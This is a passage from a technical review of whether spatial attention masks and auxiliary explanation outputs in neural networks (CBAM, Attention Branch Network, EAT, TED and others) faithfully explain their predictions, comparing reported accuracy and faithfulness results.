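A filter sum of 2.2 at the duck's head gives a weight of 0.90 there, while a sum of −2.2 over the lake gives 0.10. The filter receives only averages and maxima, so it produces the same weights for an active bill map and an active water map if both result in the same pattern. Any bias toward bills over water has to come from the channel mask or earlier layers.

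Woo and colleagues added a module called CBAM to every block of a ResNet50, and its error on ImageNet fell from 24.56% to 22.66%. The smaller ResNet18 improved much less, from 29.60% to 29.27%. Most of the ResNet50's improvement came from CBAM's channel mask, which alone lowered the error to 22.80%. The spatial mask, the only part of CBAM that produces a picture, accounts for the other 0.14 of the 1.90 points.

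A ResNet50 has 16 of these blocks, so it produces 16 spatial masks for every photograph, and none is the obvious choice for an explanation. Woo and colleagues show Grad-CAM maps instead, which seemed to cover the objects better when the network had CBAM. They conjecture that the accuracy gain comes from more accurate attention and less noise from clutter.

### The Attention Branch Network

Fukui, Hirakawa and colleagues (2018), in *Attention Branch Network*, built a network with a single mask intended as the explanation. They split an ordinary CNN into a feature extractor, which turns the photograph into feature maps, and a perception branch, which turns feature maps into the final class probabilities. Between the two they insert an attention branch, which computes the mask.

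The attention branch is a classifier modelled on CAM. Its convolutional layers produce one map per class, and the average of each map is the score of that class. CAM builds its maps from the last layer's weights after training, so it can't supply a mask during training. Fukui and colleagues therefore replace that layer with a convolution, which produces the class maps on every forward pass. Another convolution merges the class maps into one, and a sigmoid turns the result into the mask M, with values between 0 and 1.

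The perception branch then receives the features after one of two multiplications:

g′_c(x) = M(x) · g_c(x)

g′_c(x) = (1 + M(x)) · g_c(x)

where g_c is channel c of the extracted features. Every channel gets the same mask. On CIFAR-100, a ResNet110 made 24.14% errors without the branch, 23.28% with the first formula and 22.82% with the second. A ResNet44 did better with the first, but the second was slightly more accurate in the other four networks, and Fukui and colleagues made it their default. This choice matters for anyone who reads the mask as an explanation. The multiplier only runs from 1 to 2, so a place that looks completely dark in the heatmap still passes on its features at full strength.

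Both branches learn from the same class labels, and the training loss is the plain sum of their errors:

L = L_att + L_per

L_att is the classification loss of the attention branch, and L_per is that of the perception branch. Both losses train the feature extractor. L_per also trains the layers that compute the mask, because the perception branch's input depends on the mask. The network is thus trained on two outputs, but neither loss compares the mask with a reason or with a region that a person has drawn.

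The branch reduced errors on every dataset that Fukui and colleagues tried.

| Task and network | Error without the branch | Error with the branch |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet110 | 24.14% | 22.82% |
| ImageNet, VGG16 with batch normalisation | 26.24% | 25.55% |
| ImageNet, ResNet152 | 22.19% | 21.37% |
| Car models, VGG16 | 14.1% | 9.3% |
| Car models, ResNet101 | 9.8% | 2.9% |
| 40 facial attributes, ResNet101 | 9.31% | 8.93% |

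Converting the same VGG16 to CAM raised its ImageNet error to 27.42%, while the attention branch gives a heatmap without that increase. In the facial attribute network, each attribute has its own mask, and accuracy improved on 27 of the 40 attributes.

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the mask. The network with the branch also has more layers and a second classification loss, and either could improve the features even without the multiplication by M. Separating these effects would require training a network with both branches and both losses but no multiplication, and the comparisons don't include one.

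Fukui and colleagues judged by eye how well the maps worked as explanations. In a photograph with a seat belt and an Australian terrier, the mask highlighted each object, while they considered the CAM and Grad-CAM maps failures. The masks for facial attributes highlighted mouths, eyes, beards and hair. They also plotted the features of 5,000 car photographs in two dimensions. Without the mask, the features clustered by the car's pose, and with it they also separated by the car's shape. This is some evidence that multiplying by the mask changes the features in a useful way. But they didn't alter a mask or an image to test whether the network's answer depended on the highlighted places, so they showed only that the heatmaps are plausible.

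The class maps in the attention branch account exactly for that branch's scores, because each score is the average of its map. However, the network's final answer comes from the perception branch, which has several more layers and can use the features differently, so the mask may not explain that answer.

### From a high weight to a reason

Suppose a network has one feature map, a mask, and a last layer with a separate weight for each position. The following numbers are invented.

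| Place | Activation | Mask weight | Passed on | Weight in the last layer | Contribution to the waterbird score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duck's head | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Reeds | 5 | 0.8 | 4.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shore | 2 | 0.7 | 1.4 | −1 | −1.4 |
| Lake | 10 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 1 | 2.0 |

A heatmap of the mask would be brightest on the duck's head and darkest on the lake. Yet the lake contributes more than twice as much as the head, because its weight of 0.2 multiplies an activation of 10, while the head's weight of 0.9 multiplies an activation of 1. With the Attention Branch Network's default formula, the gap would be wider, 12 against 1.9. The reeds have a high mask weight and pass on the most, but the last layer doesn't use them. The shore also has a high mask weight but counts against the class, which a mask can't show because it has no negative values.

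Multiplying activation, mask weight and last-layer weight gives the right contributions. But this is the HiResCAM calculation applied to the masked features, so the explanation is then a post-hoc attribution map.

Even a correct contribution belongs to a cell of the feature map, and a cell deep in the network combines information from a wide area of the photograph. The cell over the duck's head may have a high activation partly because there is water around the head. In many networks, information can also bypass the mask. In a ResNet, CBAM weights the output of a block's convolutions, and the block then adds its input to the result. Information at a position with a weight near 0 therefore still reaches the next block through that shortcut.

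The layers that compute a mask often have access to the whole image, so they could in principle recognise the class and encode it in the choice of which cell to keep. Baumhauer and colleagues cite earlier work that found a problem of this kind in L2X, a method that trains one network to select image patches and a second to classify from them. They had a similar problem when they gave their own module a summary of the entire image, an idea from *Learn To Pay Attention*. The module learned to select just one cell per image, and they suspect that the summary had enabled it to "cheat". In such a case, the classifier does use the selected cell, but the cell's location doesn't show which evidence led to its selection.

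### The dispute over text models

In 2019, researchers publicly disputed whether attention weights explain the predictions of networks that classify text. In these classifiers, a recurrent network (usually a BiLSTM) reads the text in both directions and computes a hidden state h_t, a list of numbers, for each word. The attention mechanism gives each word a weight α_t, where the weights sum to 1, and the classifier receives the weighted sum Σ_t α_t h_t. Many papers presented the words with the highest weights as the reasons for the prediction.

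Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested two things that should hold if attention explains a network's output. First, attention should roughly agree with other measures of importance. They ranked the words of each text by attention, by gradient, and by how much the output changed when they left the word out. The average rank correlation between attention and gradients was 0.37 on film reviews and about 0.1 on a task with newsgroup posts. The gradient and leave-one-out rankings generally agreed with each other considerably better than either did with attention.

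Second, different weights should lead to a different prediction. Jain and Wallace shuffled each text's weights among its words 100 times. For many texts the prediction barely changed, even for some where a single word had held most of the weight. They then searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01. For one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the new ones highlighted "was", with the same output. An exception was the task of detecting diabetes from hospital notes, where a few words are decisive. Moving the weight away from those words did change the prediction for patients with the disease.

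Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept the correlation results but reject the argument from alternative weights. A trained network computes its attention weights from the text, using parameters learned jointly with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace overwrote the attention weights separately for each text, so they hadn't shown that any single network would produce the alternative weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter add that attention can be an explanation without being the only one.

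They ran four experiments:

- They trained networks with all weights fixed to be equal. On two news tasks this made almost no difference (an F1 score of 0.960 instead of 0.964 on one of them, where 1 is perfect). They concluded that these tasks can't settle the question, since the network doesn't need attention for them.
- They trained the same network from eight random starting points to measure how much the weights vary anyway. For patients without diabetes they varied a lot, which makes the alternative weights in those cases less impressive.
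- They gave the weights to a simpler model that processes each word without its neighbours. On film reviews, this model scored 0.863 with equal weights, 0.888 with weights it learned itself, and 0.905 with the BiLSTM's weights.
- They trained a second network to copy the first one's predictions while moving its attention away from the first one's. On film reviews it matched the original's score with clearly different weights, although the weights were less extreme than those of Jain and Wallace. When the simpler model used these weights, its score fell to 0.700.

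The simpler model's results are good evidence that trained attention picks out words useful for the task. They don't establish that the original network relied on those words, and the fourth experiment shows that two networks can give nearly the same predictions with different attention. Wiegreffe and Pinter themselves say this should give pause to anyone who wants one true, faithful interpretation from attention, so the two papers disagree less than their titles suggest.

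Later work narrowed the dispute a little. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried to train such second networks for question answering and for judging whether one sentence follows from another, but the method failed to produce different attention on either task. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) changed the training to keep each hidden state closer to its own word, so less information leaked between words and there was less room for alternative weights.

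### What carries over to CNNs

Jain and Wallace's explanation for their results applies to images too. They attributed the results to the hidden states, each of which can contain information about every word in the text. When they used a simple encoder that handles each word alone, the correlation with gradients on film reviews rose from 0.37 to about 0.65. They note that text models with convolutions fall between these two cases. In an image CNN, the mixing increases with depth. The cells of an early mask correspond to small patches of the photograph, but many layers separate them from the decision. A late mask is close to the decision, but its cells mix information from much of the image.

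Wiegreffe and Pinter's question of whether the network needs its attention also applies here. The attention branch improved a ResNet152 on ImageNet by only 0.82 points, so a network without a mask classifies nearly as many images correctly. Car model recognition, where the ResNet101 gained 6.9 points, would be a better task for finding masks that the network needs.

In the text models, the attention weights compete because they have to add up to 1. CBAM and the Attention Branch Network use sigmoids instead, so every position could have a high weight at once, which makes CNN masks look worse as explanations. Baumhauer and colleagues tried masks of this kind and found them poorly focused, which they attribute to the lack of competition. The missing constraint should also make it easier to find different masks that give the same answer, though this is an untested guess.

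### Direct tests of masks in CNNs

There are few direct tests. Puhan and Priya (2026), in *Understanding the Effect of Visual Attention in CNNs*, trained networks on CIFAR-100, switched off one attention module at a time, and measured the change in the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus that of its strongest rival. They compared the actual change with a prediction from the gradient:

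predicted change = d · [(W − 1) ⊙ F]

where F is the features before the mask, W the mask weights and d the gradient of the margin with respect to F. The term (W − 1) ⊙ F is what the mask adds to or takes away from each feature. In the example with the lake, and with the waterbird score in place of the margin, the mask changes the score by −0.1 at the head, 0 at the reeds, +0.6 at the shore and −8 at the lake. The mask's largest effect is at the place with the lowest weight.

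For the last CBAM module in a network, the correlation between the predicted and actual changes was 1.00 in four ResNets and 0.90 in MobileNetV2. Puhan and Priya also trained ResNet-18s with a single module at different depths. The correlation was again 1.00 in the last of the four stages, but 0.77 in the third, 0.68 in the second and −0.04 in the first. So the weights, the features and the gradient are enough to calculate what a late mask does, but not what an early one does. The late result is less surprising than it looks, since very little computation follows the last module. It also concerns the effect of the whole mask, and doesn't show whether the most heavily weighted places are the ones the decision depends on.

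In these experiments, adding CBAM to every block raised accuracy in four of the five networks. The ResNet-50 rose from 75.96% to 77.82%, but the ResNet-18 fell from 76.88% to 76.19%. A single CBAM module also made the ResNet-18 slightly less accurate at all four depths, although differences of a few tenths of a point could be chance.

Mitsuhara, Fukui and colleagues (2019), in *Embedding Human Knowledge into Deep Neural Network via Attention Map*, edited the masks by hand. They took 1,000 ImageNet photographs that an Attention Branch Network had misclassified and redrew each mask to highlight the correct object. In one photograph, moving the highlight from a football to a Dalmatian changed the answer from "soccer ball" to "Dalmatian". The edits corrected the network's answer for 16.8% of the photographs, so the mask can affect the answer, but the network stayed wrong on the rest even with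 the correct object highlighted. The test did not compare these edits with random ones, which would also correct some errors by luck. Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection also applies, because the network would not have computed the edited masks itself.

Mitsuhara and colleagues also ran deletion and insertion tests on the network's own masks and compared the results with Grad-CAM's. A lower score is better for deletion, and a higher score is better for insertion.

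| Images and network | Deletion, Grad-CAM | Deletion, mask | Insertion, Grad-CAM | Insertion, mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, ResNet18 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Birds, ResNet34 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| Birds, ResNet50 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| Retinas, ResNet18 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Retinas, ResNet34 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Retinas, ResNet50 | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.75 | 0.65 |

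The masks scored better than the Grad-CAM maps on birds with the two larger networks and worse everywhere else. If being part of the computation made a mask faithful, the masks should not have scored worse than post-hoc maps on all six retina scores. However, Mitsuhara and colleagues don't specify whether the Grad-CAM maps came from the same networks as the masks, and these scores are hard to compare between networks.

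Baumhauer and colleagues changed the design so that a low weight excludes a cell. Their module computes soft weights during training, but afterwards it either keeps or drops each of the 49 cells in the last feature map. The classifier then averages only the cells that remain. Accuracy fell from 83.6% to 82.3% on 120 dog breeds, and from 67.9% to 67.2% on 200 bird species. A variant that also ignored small weights during training had no measurable loss of accuracy on the birds.

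This removes the problem of the lake with a weight of 0.2, because a dropped cell passes on nothing. Each remaining cell still mixes information from a wide area. To test their heatmaps, Baumhauer and colleagues compared this variant's soft weights with LIME scores for the original network, which lacks the module. The rank correlation was 0.37 for cats and dogs, 0.47 for dog breeds and 0.37 for birds, against 0.47, 0.33 and 0.08 for CAM. The module agreed with LIME more than CAM did on two of the three datasets, but its agreement was moderate at best. In a separate study with 62 volunteers, 71% of answers favored the module's heatmaps and 14% favored CAM's, which is evidence of plausibility.

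*Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (2026) evaluated learned spatial masks with insertion and deletion tests and also measured accuracy after swapping the backgrounds. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) audits the explanations of networks including a ResNet18 with CBAM.

Such tests are still uncommon in applied work, where papers often say that attention makes a network interpretable and then show a different kind of map. *Multi-Head Explainer* (Sun and Liò, 2025) adds an attention gate to a ResNet-18. The gate weights whole channels and so has no spatial pattern to display, and the paper's heatmaps are a form of class activation map. *Improving robustness in X-ray image classification through attention mechanisms* (Alammar et al., 2026) concludes that its attention layers focused on meaningful areas of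 the X-rays, and supports this with Grad-CAM and occlusion. *A Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Framework for Brain Tumor MRI Classification* (2026) places CBAM after the last convolutional layer and says that CBAM's spatial mask localises tumour-relevant regions and suppresses the skull and background. It leaves comparing the network with and without CBAM to future work.

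## Training the network to predict its reasons as a second task

CBAM and the Attention Branch Network learn their masks from class labels alone, so their training includes no information about what counts as a good reason for an answer. Training an explanation output on labels such as "webbed feet" and "flat bill" adds that information.

*Where is the Model Looking At?* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) makes a detailed case for this approach. When an ordinary ResNet50 classified an indigo bunting, its Grad-CAM map covered some of the leaves and branches around the bird, and for aircraft the map spilled onto the runway. Nearly all the birds in the dataset appear in their usual habitat, so training on class labels alone does not favor the bird's features over the habitat's. The paper argues that adding attribute labels should favor the bird, because the background carries no evidence about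 whether a throat is yellow, so the trunk has to develop features of the throat. The class branch uses the same trunk, so it comes to depend on the bird as well. Such a network should be more accurate, especially on photographs with unusual backgrounds, and it can list the bird's features as its reasons.

An unrelated team, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2020), make a similar case for driving in *Explainable Object-induced Action Decision for Autonomous Vehicles*. A busy street contains dozens of objects, but only a few should affect what the car does. If the label is just "slow down", the network has to learn which objects those are without being told. The label "slow down, because the traffic light is red" identifies the relevant object. On this view, explanations provide additional training information, and producing them does not make the network worse at the main task.

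### The class and its attributes side by side

Xu, Wang and colleagues call their framework EAT (Explainable Attribute-based Multi-task). It starts from an ordinary CNN, divided into a trunk f_img and a class classifier g_c, and adds one classifier g_a^k for each attribute k:

v = f_img(x)

c_p = g_c(v)

a_k = g_a^k(v)

Here v is the trunk's output for image x, c_p holds the preliminary class scores, and a_k is the prediction for attribute k. Up to this point, EAT is the standard layout of one trunk with several branches. It then feeds the branches' answers into another network, the integrated classifier g_i:

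E_a = emb_a(a), E_p = emb_p(c_p)

c_i = g_i([E_a; E_p])

The two emb functions convert each attribute prediction, and the preliminary class prediction, into lists of numbers of equal length. Stacked together, these lists form a grid with one row per attribute and a final row for the class. A small three-layer CNN reads the grid and produces a second set of class scores, c_i (the i stands for "integrated"). The final scores combine the two sets:

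c = λc_p + ηc_i

In this formula, λ and η weight the scores, not the losses. Xu and colleagues set them between 0.5 and 1.5, depending on the dataset and the network. With both at 1, an image of a duck that scores 2.0 for waterbird in the direct branch and 1.2 in the integrated classifier gets a combined score of 3.2. The training loss is the classification error of c plus the average error of the attribute predictions.

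To find its reasons, EAT computes the slope of the final score with respect to every number in the attribute rows, then adds up the slopes in each row:

W = ∂c/∂E_a

s_k = Σ_j W_kj

EAT puts the three attributes with the highest s_k into a sentence. For a common yellowthroat, the yellow throat came first. EAT can also backpropagate from a single attribute's prediction to make a heatmap, so a user can check whether "underparts colour" corresponds to the belly.

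Adding up the slopes has the same weakness as Grad-CAM's averaging. If an attribute's row contains 2 and −1, and the slopes are 0.5 and −0.5, the slopes sum to 0 and the attribute appears irrelevant. Multiplying each slope by its number before adding gives 2 × 0.5 + (−1) × (−0.5) = 1.5, a better estimate of what the row contributes to the score.

The labels take little work because Xu and colleagues set them per class, so every photograph of a species has the same attributes. CUB, a dataset of 200 bird species, needs 200 × 312 = 62,400 labels this way, while labelling the 312 attributes separately in all 11,788 photographs would take about 3.7 million. For a set of 17 aircraft types, the researchers chose 24 attributes themselves and labelled them within a day.

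### Higher accuracy and more attribution on the bird

Xu and colleagues measured how far the Grad-CAM maps concentrate on the object with a foreground ratio:

ratio = (average attribution per pixel on the object) / (average attribution per pixel elsewhere)

A map with evenly spread values has a foreground ratio of 1. On CUB, both accuracy and this ratio rose for all five networks.

| Network | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, with EAT | Foreground ratio, ordinary | Foreground ratio, with EAT |
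|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 68.33% | 71.05% | 3.36 | 5.27 |
| ResNet18 | 75.35% | 77.58% | 3.44 | 5.39 |
| ResNet50 | 83.27% | 83.96% | 3.70 | 6.04 |
| PnasNet5 | 84.60% | 85.10% | 3.95 | 6.35 |
| DFL | 85.82% | 86.17% | 3.89 | 6.21 |

If the bird fills a fifth of the photograph, the ResNet50's change from 3.70 to 6.04 means the share of attribution on the bird rises from 48% to 60%.

Accuracy also rose for every network they tried on the aircraft and on SUN, a dataset of 717 kinds of scene, making 14 gains in 14 comparisons. That consistency is better evidence than any single gain. The ResNet18's accuracy on aircraft, for example, rose from 89.87% to 90.18%, a difference of at most about six photographs in a dataset of 1,945.

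The cause of the gains is harder to identify. EAT adds the attribute loss and the integrated classifier together, and the results include no network with only one of them, so the extra layers could account for part of the improvement. The largest gain for a ResNet50 was on SUN, where accuracy rose from 42.47% to 44.98%. Recognizing a scene such as a kitchen or a forest depends on the whole picture, so this gain probably didn't come from steering the trunk away from the background. However, the network was also wrong more than half the time on SUN, which left it more room to improve.

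The accuracy figures also don't show whether the network relies less on the background, which is the central claim. The test photographs show the same species in the same habitats as the training photographs, so a network that identified species by their habitat would still do well on them. Changing the backgrounds, as in Waterbirds, would have tested the claim directly.

The remaining measure, the foreground ratio, compares a map with the object's outline, so it measures plausibility. Xu and colleagues ran no deletion or insertion test. The maps they compared also explain scores that were computed differently. In EAT, the final score depends on the attribute classifiers and the integrated classifier as well as the original class branch. Grad-CAM is only guaranteed to match the feature maps' contributions when they are followed by pooling and a single layer. Mapping c_p alone in the jointly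 trained network would have been a cleaner comparison.

### When the background predicts the attributes too

The steering argument assumes that the background is no help in predicting attributes. With per-class labels, this is often false, because anything that predicts the species also predicts the species' attributes. If b is the background, the chance that an image has a positive label for attribute k is

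P(a_k = 1 | b) = Σ_c P(c | b) A_ck

where A_ck is 1 if class c has the attribute and 0 if it doesn't. Take the Waterbirds training images, with 95% of the birds on their usual background, and suppose that exactly the waterbirds have the label "webbed feet". A network that detects only water then gets this label right 95% of the time, as often as it gets the class right. The second task gives training another reason to keep the water feature.

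Attributes that vary within a habitat are more useful. Suppose two species live on lakes and two in forests, and one species in each habitat has a yellow belly. The trunk then can't predict belly color from the water in the background and has to use features of the bird. CUB must contain many such cases, since it has far more species than habitats. But the class labels already train the trunk to use features of the bird, because it needs them to tell apart two species from the same lake. The attribute label adds only the more direct hint that Ruder describes.

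Even with a good attribute, the network still learns the water feature. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the class loss strengthens a bill feature and a water feature by 0.4 each, and the attribute loss adds 0.3 for the bill and nothing for the water. The bill feature then grows faster, by 0.7, but the water feature still grows by 0.4. It stops growing only when the class loss is so low that more evidence makes little difference, or when the trunk runs out of capacity.

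Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2022) go further in *Improving Multi-Task Generalization via Regularizing Spurious Correlation*, arguing that multi-task learning can make a network rely more on shortcuts. Their example is a network that recognises cows and also classifies scenes. The scene task forces the trunk to represent pasture well, and the cow branch can then use pasture to predict cows. If the answers to two yes-or-no tasks agree in 90% of the training images, and yes and no are equally common in each task, knowing one answer raises the odds of the same answer to the other from 1:1 to 9:1. The best classifier for the training data will therefore use features from the other task, and will fail when the relation between the tasks changes.

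One test of this used images of two handwritten digits side by side, where each task was to read one digit and the correlation between the digits changed after training. Training on both tasks raised training accuracy slightly, from 98.1% to 98.7%, but lowered validation accuracy from 87.4% to 84.6%. The share of the gradient that fell on the wrong digit rose from 0.261 to 0.328. Gradients measure reliance imperfectly, but the drop in validation accuracy also suggests that the network relied more on the wrong digit. In a second artificial dataset, the corresponding share rose from 0.128 to 0.246 and validation accuracy fell from 90.6% to 88.2%.

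Hu and colleagues used a second task about a different object, whereas "yellow throat" describes the bird itself. Their result therefore applies to attributes only to the extent that something other than the bird predicts the labels. Per-class labelling makes this possible. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that some SUN attributes, such as "business", have no visible evidence in the photograph, so the network has to work out the category first and then infer the attribute that is supposed to explain it.

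The bird labels have a milder form of the same problem. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) used a common version of CUB with 112 attributes and compared its per-class labels with the labels that people gave to individual photographs. The two agree on only about 82% of pairs of photograph and attribute. Some disagreements arise because the bird's pose hides its legs, because females differ from males, or because the labeller made a mistake. Counting only the labels that people were certain about raises the agreement to just 84% or so. A network that reported exactly what was visible would therefore score about 82% on the per-class labels. To score much higher, it has to recognise the species and report what is typical of it. If it always recognised the species, it could score 100% by looking up the attributes in a table.

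EAT's attribute accuracy on CUB is between 89% and 93%. This is not directly comparable with the 82%, because EAT uses all 312 attributes, most of which are absent from any given bird. The attributes come in 28 groups, such as belly colours and bill shapes. If every bird had exactly one attribute from each group, a network that always predicted "absent" would be right for 284 of the 312, or 91%. The ResNet50's accuracy is 91.15%. Some birds have several attributes from the same group, so always predicting "absent" may score lower than 91%, but the high accuracy is still weak evidence that the network detects the attributes.

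Saralajew and colleagues also examined where attribute predictions come from. They built networks in which each attribute score depends on one small patch of the photograph, so the score can be traced to a location. With per-class labels, the networks often used the bird's head to predict attributes of its body, wings and tail. This is a sensible strategy because the head is a good guide to the species, but it means that a prediction of "striped wing" can be based on the head. A foreground ratio would not have detected the problem, because the networks did not use the background in these cases.

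Attribute-based explanations can also be unreliable when the attributes are added after training rather than learned jointly with the class. *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett, 2025) studied networks of this kind. For each attribute, a program finds the direction in the trained network's feature space that best separates photographs with the attribute from those without it. On CUB, the attributes that mattered most for a prediction were often absent from the photograph, and when they were present, the heatmap frequently covered the whole bird or the wrong part. Aysel and colleagues blame this partly on attributes that naturally occur together.

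### The route around the attributes

The class prediction may not depend on the attribute predictions, even when those are right and come from the right places. In EAT, the preliminary class scores c_p come straight from the trunk and reach the final answer through both the term λc_p and the class row in the integrated classifier's grid. Suppose the direct branch gives the duck 2.0 for waterbird and 0.5 for landbird, and the integrated classifier gives it 1.2 and 0.7. If correcting the attributes swapped the integrated classifier's two scores, the totals would change from 3.2 and 1.2 to 2.7 and 1.7, and the answer would still be waterbird.

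The list of reasons would not show this, because EAT ranks the attributes only against one another. It prints three of them whether the attributes account for most of the score or almost none of it. Maeda, Horii and colleagues describe a related network that estimates attributes in a middle layer and uses them to predict the class, and report that both interpretability and accuracy improved. But if the network can also use other features, this design doesn't show how much the prediction depends on the attributes.

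One way to test whether a network's answer depends on the attributes it predicts is to change them and see whether the answer changes. *Interactive image diagnosis using test-time backpropagation from the auxiliary task* (Shimaya, 2026) did this with a convolutional detector for malignant masses in mammograms that also predicts attributes radiologists use, such as the shape and margin of a mass. Some versions had separate branches for the diagnosis and the attributes. In others, the diagnosis also used the predicted attributes along with the image features. Shimaya then replaced the predicted attributes with the correct ones, as a radiologist might. The scores below are average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when the detector finds more malignant masses with fewer false alarms. The detector without any attributes scored 60.5.

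| Attributes predicted | Separate branches | Separate branches, features adjusted | Attributes feed the diagnosis | Attributes feed the diagnosis, then corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 59.2 | 59.1 | 59.7 | 59.7 |
| Margin | 63.2 | 64.7 | 61.9 | 61.9 |
| Distortion | 62.3 | 62.5 | 61.2 | 61.1 |
| Overall assessment | 62.4 | 69.8 | 61.6 | 68.9 |
| Margin, distortion and assessment | 64.6 | 73.4 | 61.1 | 67.7 |

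Correcting the shape, the margin or the distortion made practically no difference to the diagnosis. A user could have read "spiculated margin" next to a diagnosis of cancer and taken it as the reason, when the diagnosis hardly depended on that output. Shimaya suggests that the image features, which stay the same when these outputs are corrected, dominate the diagnosis. Only correcting the overall assessment had a large effect, but this is a radiologist's rating of how suspicious the mass looks, so it is closer to a second diagnosis than to a reason.

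The "features adjusted" column tests whether the two tasks share anything in the trunk. After training, Shimaya changes the image features f slightly in the direction that makes the attribute branch agree with the correct attribute, and computes the diagnosis again:

f′ = f − α ∂L_attribute/∂f

where α sets the size of the change. If the two branches read different features, this would leave the diagnosis alone. With the correct margin, the score rose from 63.2 to 64.7, while random margins left it at 63.2. So the branches do share some features, as the steering argument requires, though for the margin the effect is small.

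Shimaya's results on accuracy are mixed. Predicting the margin helped with mammograms but lowered the score on lung scans from 56.6 to 54.9. Predicting shape made results slightly worse on mammograms, possibly because shape is only weakly related to malignancy there. At a strict setting of one false alarm per ten images, the separate-branch detector found 52.1% of cancers without attributes and 56.2% with the attributes combined, but no single attribute improved on 52.1%. A network can also improve at diagnosis and still give poor reasons. The one that predicted margins got them right for 112 of 270 masses, or 41%.

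### Lesion groups, driving reasons, captions and sentences

Other researchers have trained networks to give reasons in different forms, and their studies used different labels and measured different things. Codella, Hind and colleagues (2019), in *Teaching AI to Explain its Decisions Using Embeddings and Multi-Task Learning*, trained a skin-cancer classifier to name a group of lesions that look alike. The driving network of Xu, Yang and colleagues picks from a list of 21 reasons. Sipper (2024), in *Task and Explanation Network*, trained a network to predict words used in picture captions. Park, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Multimodal Explanations*, trained one to generate a sentence and a heatmap.

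| Study | Labels needed for the explanation | Main task without and with the explanation output | Score of the explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codella and colleagues | One of 47 groups for each of 2,000 training images | 70.5% without, 63.3% to 71.5% with | Up to 44.7% agreement with a person's groups |
| Xu, Yang and colleagues | Reasons for 22,924 video clips | F1 of 0.675 without, up to 0.734 with | F1 of 0.422 against workers' reasons |
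| Sipper | Five captions for each of 118,287 images | No comparison | 52% to 54% of the words appear in the captions |
| Park and colleagues | 31,536 sentences for questions about images, 37,821 for activities | No comparison | Similarity to human sentences and masks, and human judgement |

Every score in the last column measures plausibility, because it compares the output with something people supplied. Codella and colleagues intend this. Their framework, Teaching Explanations for Decisions (TED), adds an explanation to each training example in terms the eventual user understands. They think precise descriptions of how a model reached its decision are more relevant to the people who build systems than to the people who use them. A doctor, for example, may find "this resembles these twenty melanomas" more helpful than a heatmap.

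In the skin-cancer test, a non-expert had sorted the images into 20 groups of melanomas, 12 of seborrhoeic keratoses (a harmless growth) and 15 of ordinary moles. One branch of an AlexNet predicted the diagnosis and another predicted the group. Codella and colleagues tried nine values of λ, the weight of the group loss. Only λ = 25 gave higher diagnostic accuracy than the ordinary network, by one percentage point, or six of the 600 test images. With nine attempts, one small gain could easily be luck, though they describe it as a clear benefit of sharing information. The groups were more useful in another method, which trained the network to give similar internal features to lesions from the same group and then diagnosed a new lesion from its nearest neighbours. This method reached 73.3% accuracy.

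Each group contains only one diagnosis, so the right group implies the right diagnosis. But the two branches predict independently, so the network can diagnose a melanoma and assign the same lesion to a group of harmless moles. Such a contradiction would at least warn the doctor. Agreement between the branches, however, doesn't show that either used the other's evidence.

The driving study has the clearest gain in accuracy. Xu, Yang and colleagues selected crowded street scenes and had online workers mark which of four actions were possible and why. As they raised λ, the weight of the loss on reasons, the F1 score for actions rose from 0.675 at λ = 0 to 0.696, 0.709 and then 0.734 at λ = 1. The rarer actions improved most. F1 rose from 0.419 to 0.630 for moving left, but only from 0.758 to 0.781 for stopping. The researchers conclude that training on reasons keeps the network from overfitting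 where examples are few. Training on actions barely improved the prediction of reasons, which scored 0.422 in the joint network and 0.418 in a network trained only on reasons.

Each reason in the study's list belongs to a particular action. "Traffic light is green", for example, is a reason to move forward. The reasons may therefore help just because they are more detailed action labels. Training with 21 other facts about each scene, such as the weather or the number of parked cars, would show whether it matters that the labels are reasons. The study doesn't make this comparison or test whether the chosen action changes when someone erases the traffic light from the picture.

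Some of the reasons are also wrong. *VLMs Guided Interpretable Decision Making for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the labels as often vague or inaccurate, and gives an example where the reason is a green traffic light but no light is visible. The workers labelled five-second clips while the network receives only the last frame, which may explain some of these cases. A network trained on such a picture can learn to give this reason only by guessing from something else, perhaps the movement of other cars, and would then report a green light it hasn't detected.

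Sipper's network, TENet, is the simplest of the four. It is an ordinary CNN, such as a ResNet50, with two final layers, one for 91 kinds of object and one for the 1,000 most frequent caption words. The training loss is the sum of the two layers' errors. For each picture, TENet outputs three objects and ten words. About 64% of the objects it lists are in the picture, but a photograph with only a cat in it can score at most one in three, which lowers the average. For one photograph, TENet listed a person, a tie and a dining table, with words including "man", "standing", "cake", "red" and "young". These words describe the picture, but "young" isn't a reason to think it contains a table. Sipper argues that networks should always explain their output, and notes that researchers don't agree on what an explanation is.

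Park and colleagues tested whether a model can learn to explain its answers from image descriptions, which are cheap to collect. They trained the same model either on general descriptions or on sentences that people wrote to justify an answer. Training on justifications produced more plausible explanations. For questions about images, judges rated the model's explanation at least as good as a human's in 45.1% of cases after training on justifications and in 34.5% after training on descriptions. For pictures of activities, the figures were 38.2% and 22.9%.

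Their model first answers the question, then computes a heatmap from the image, the question and its answer, and then writes a sentence based on the parts of the image the heatmap highlights. The explanation is part of a trained system, but it can't affect the answer because it comes afterwards. Park and colleagues describe it as justifying the answer post hoc.

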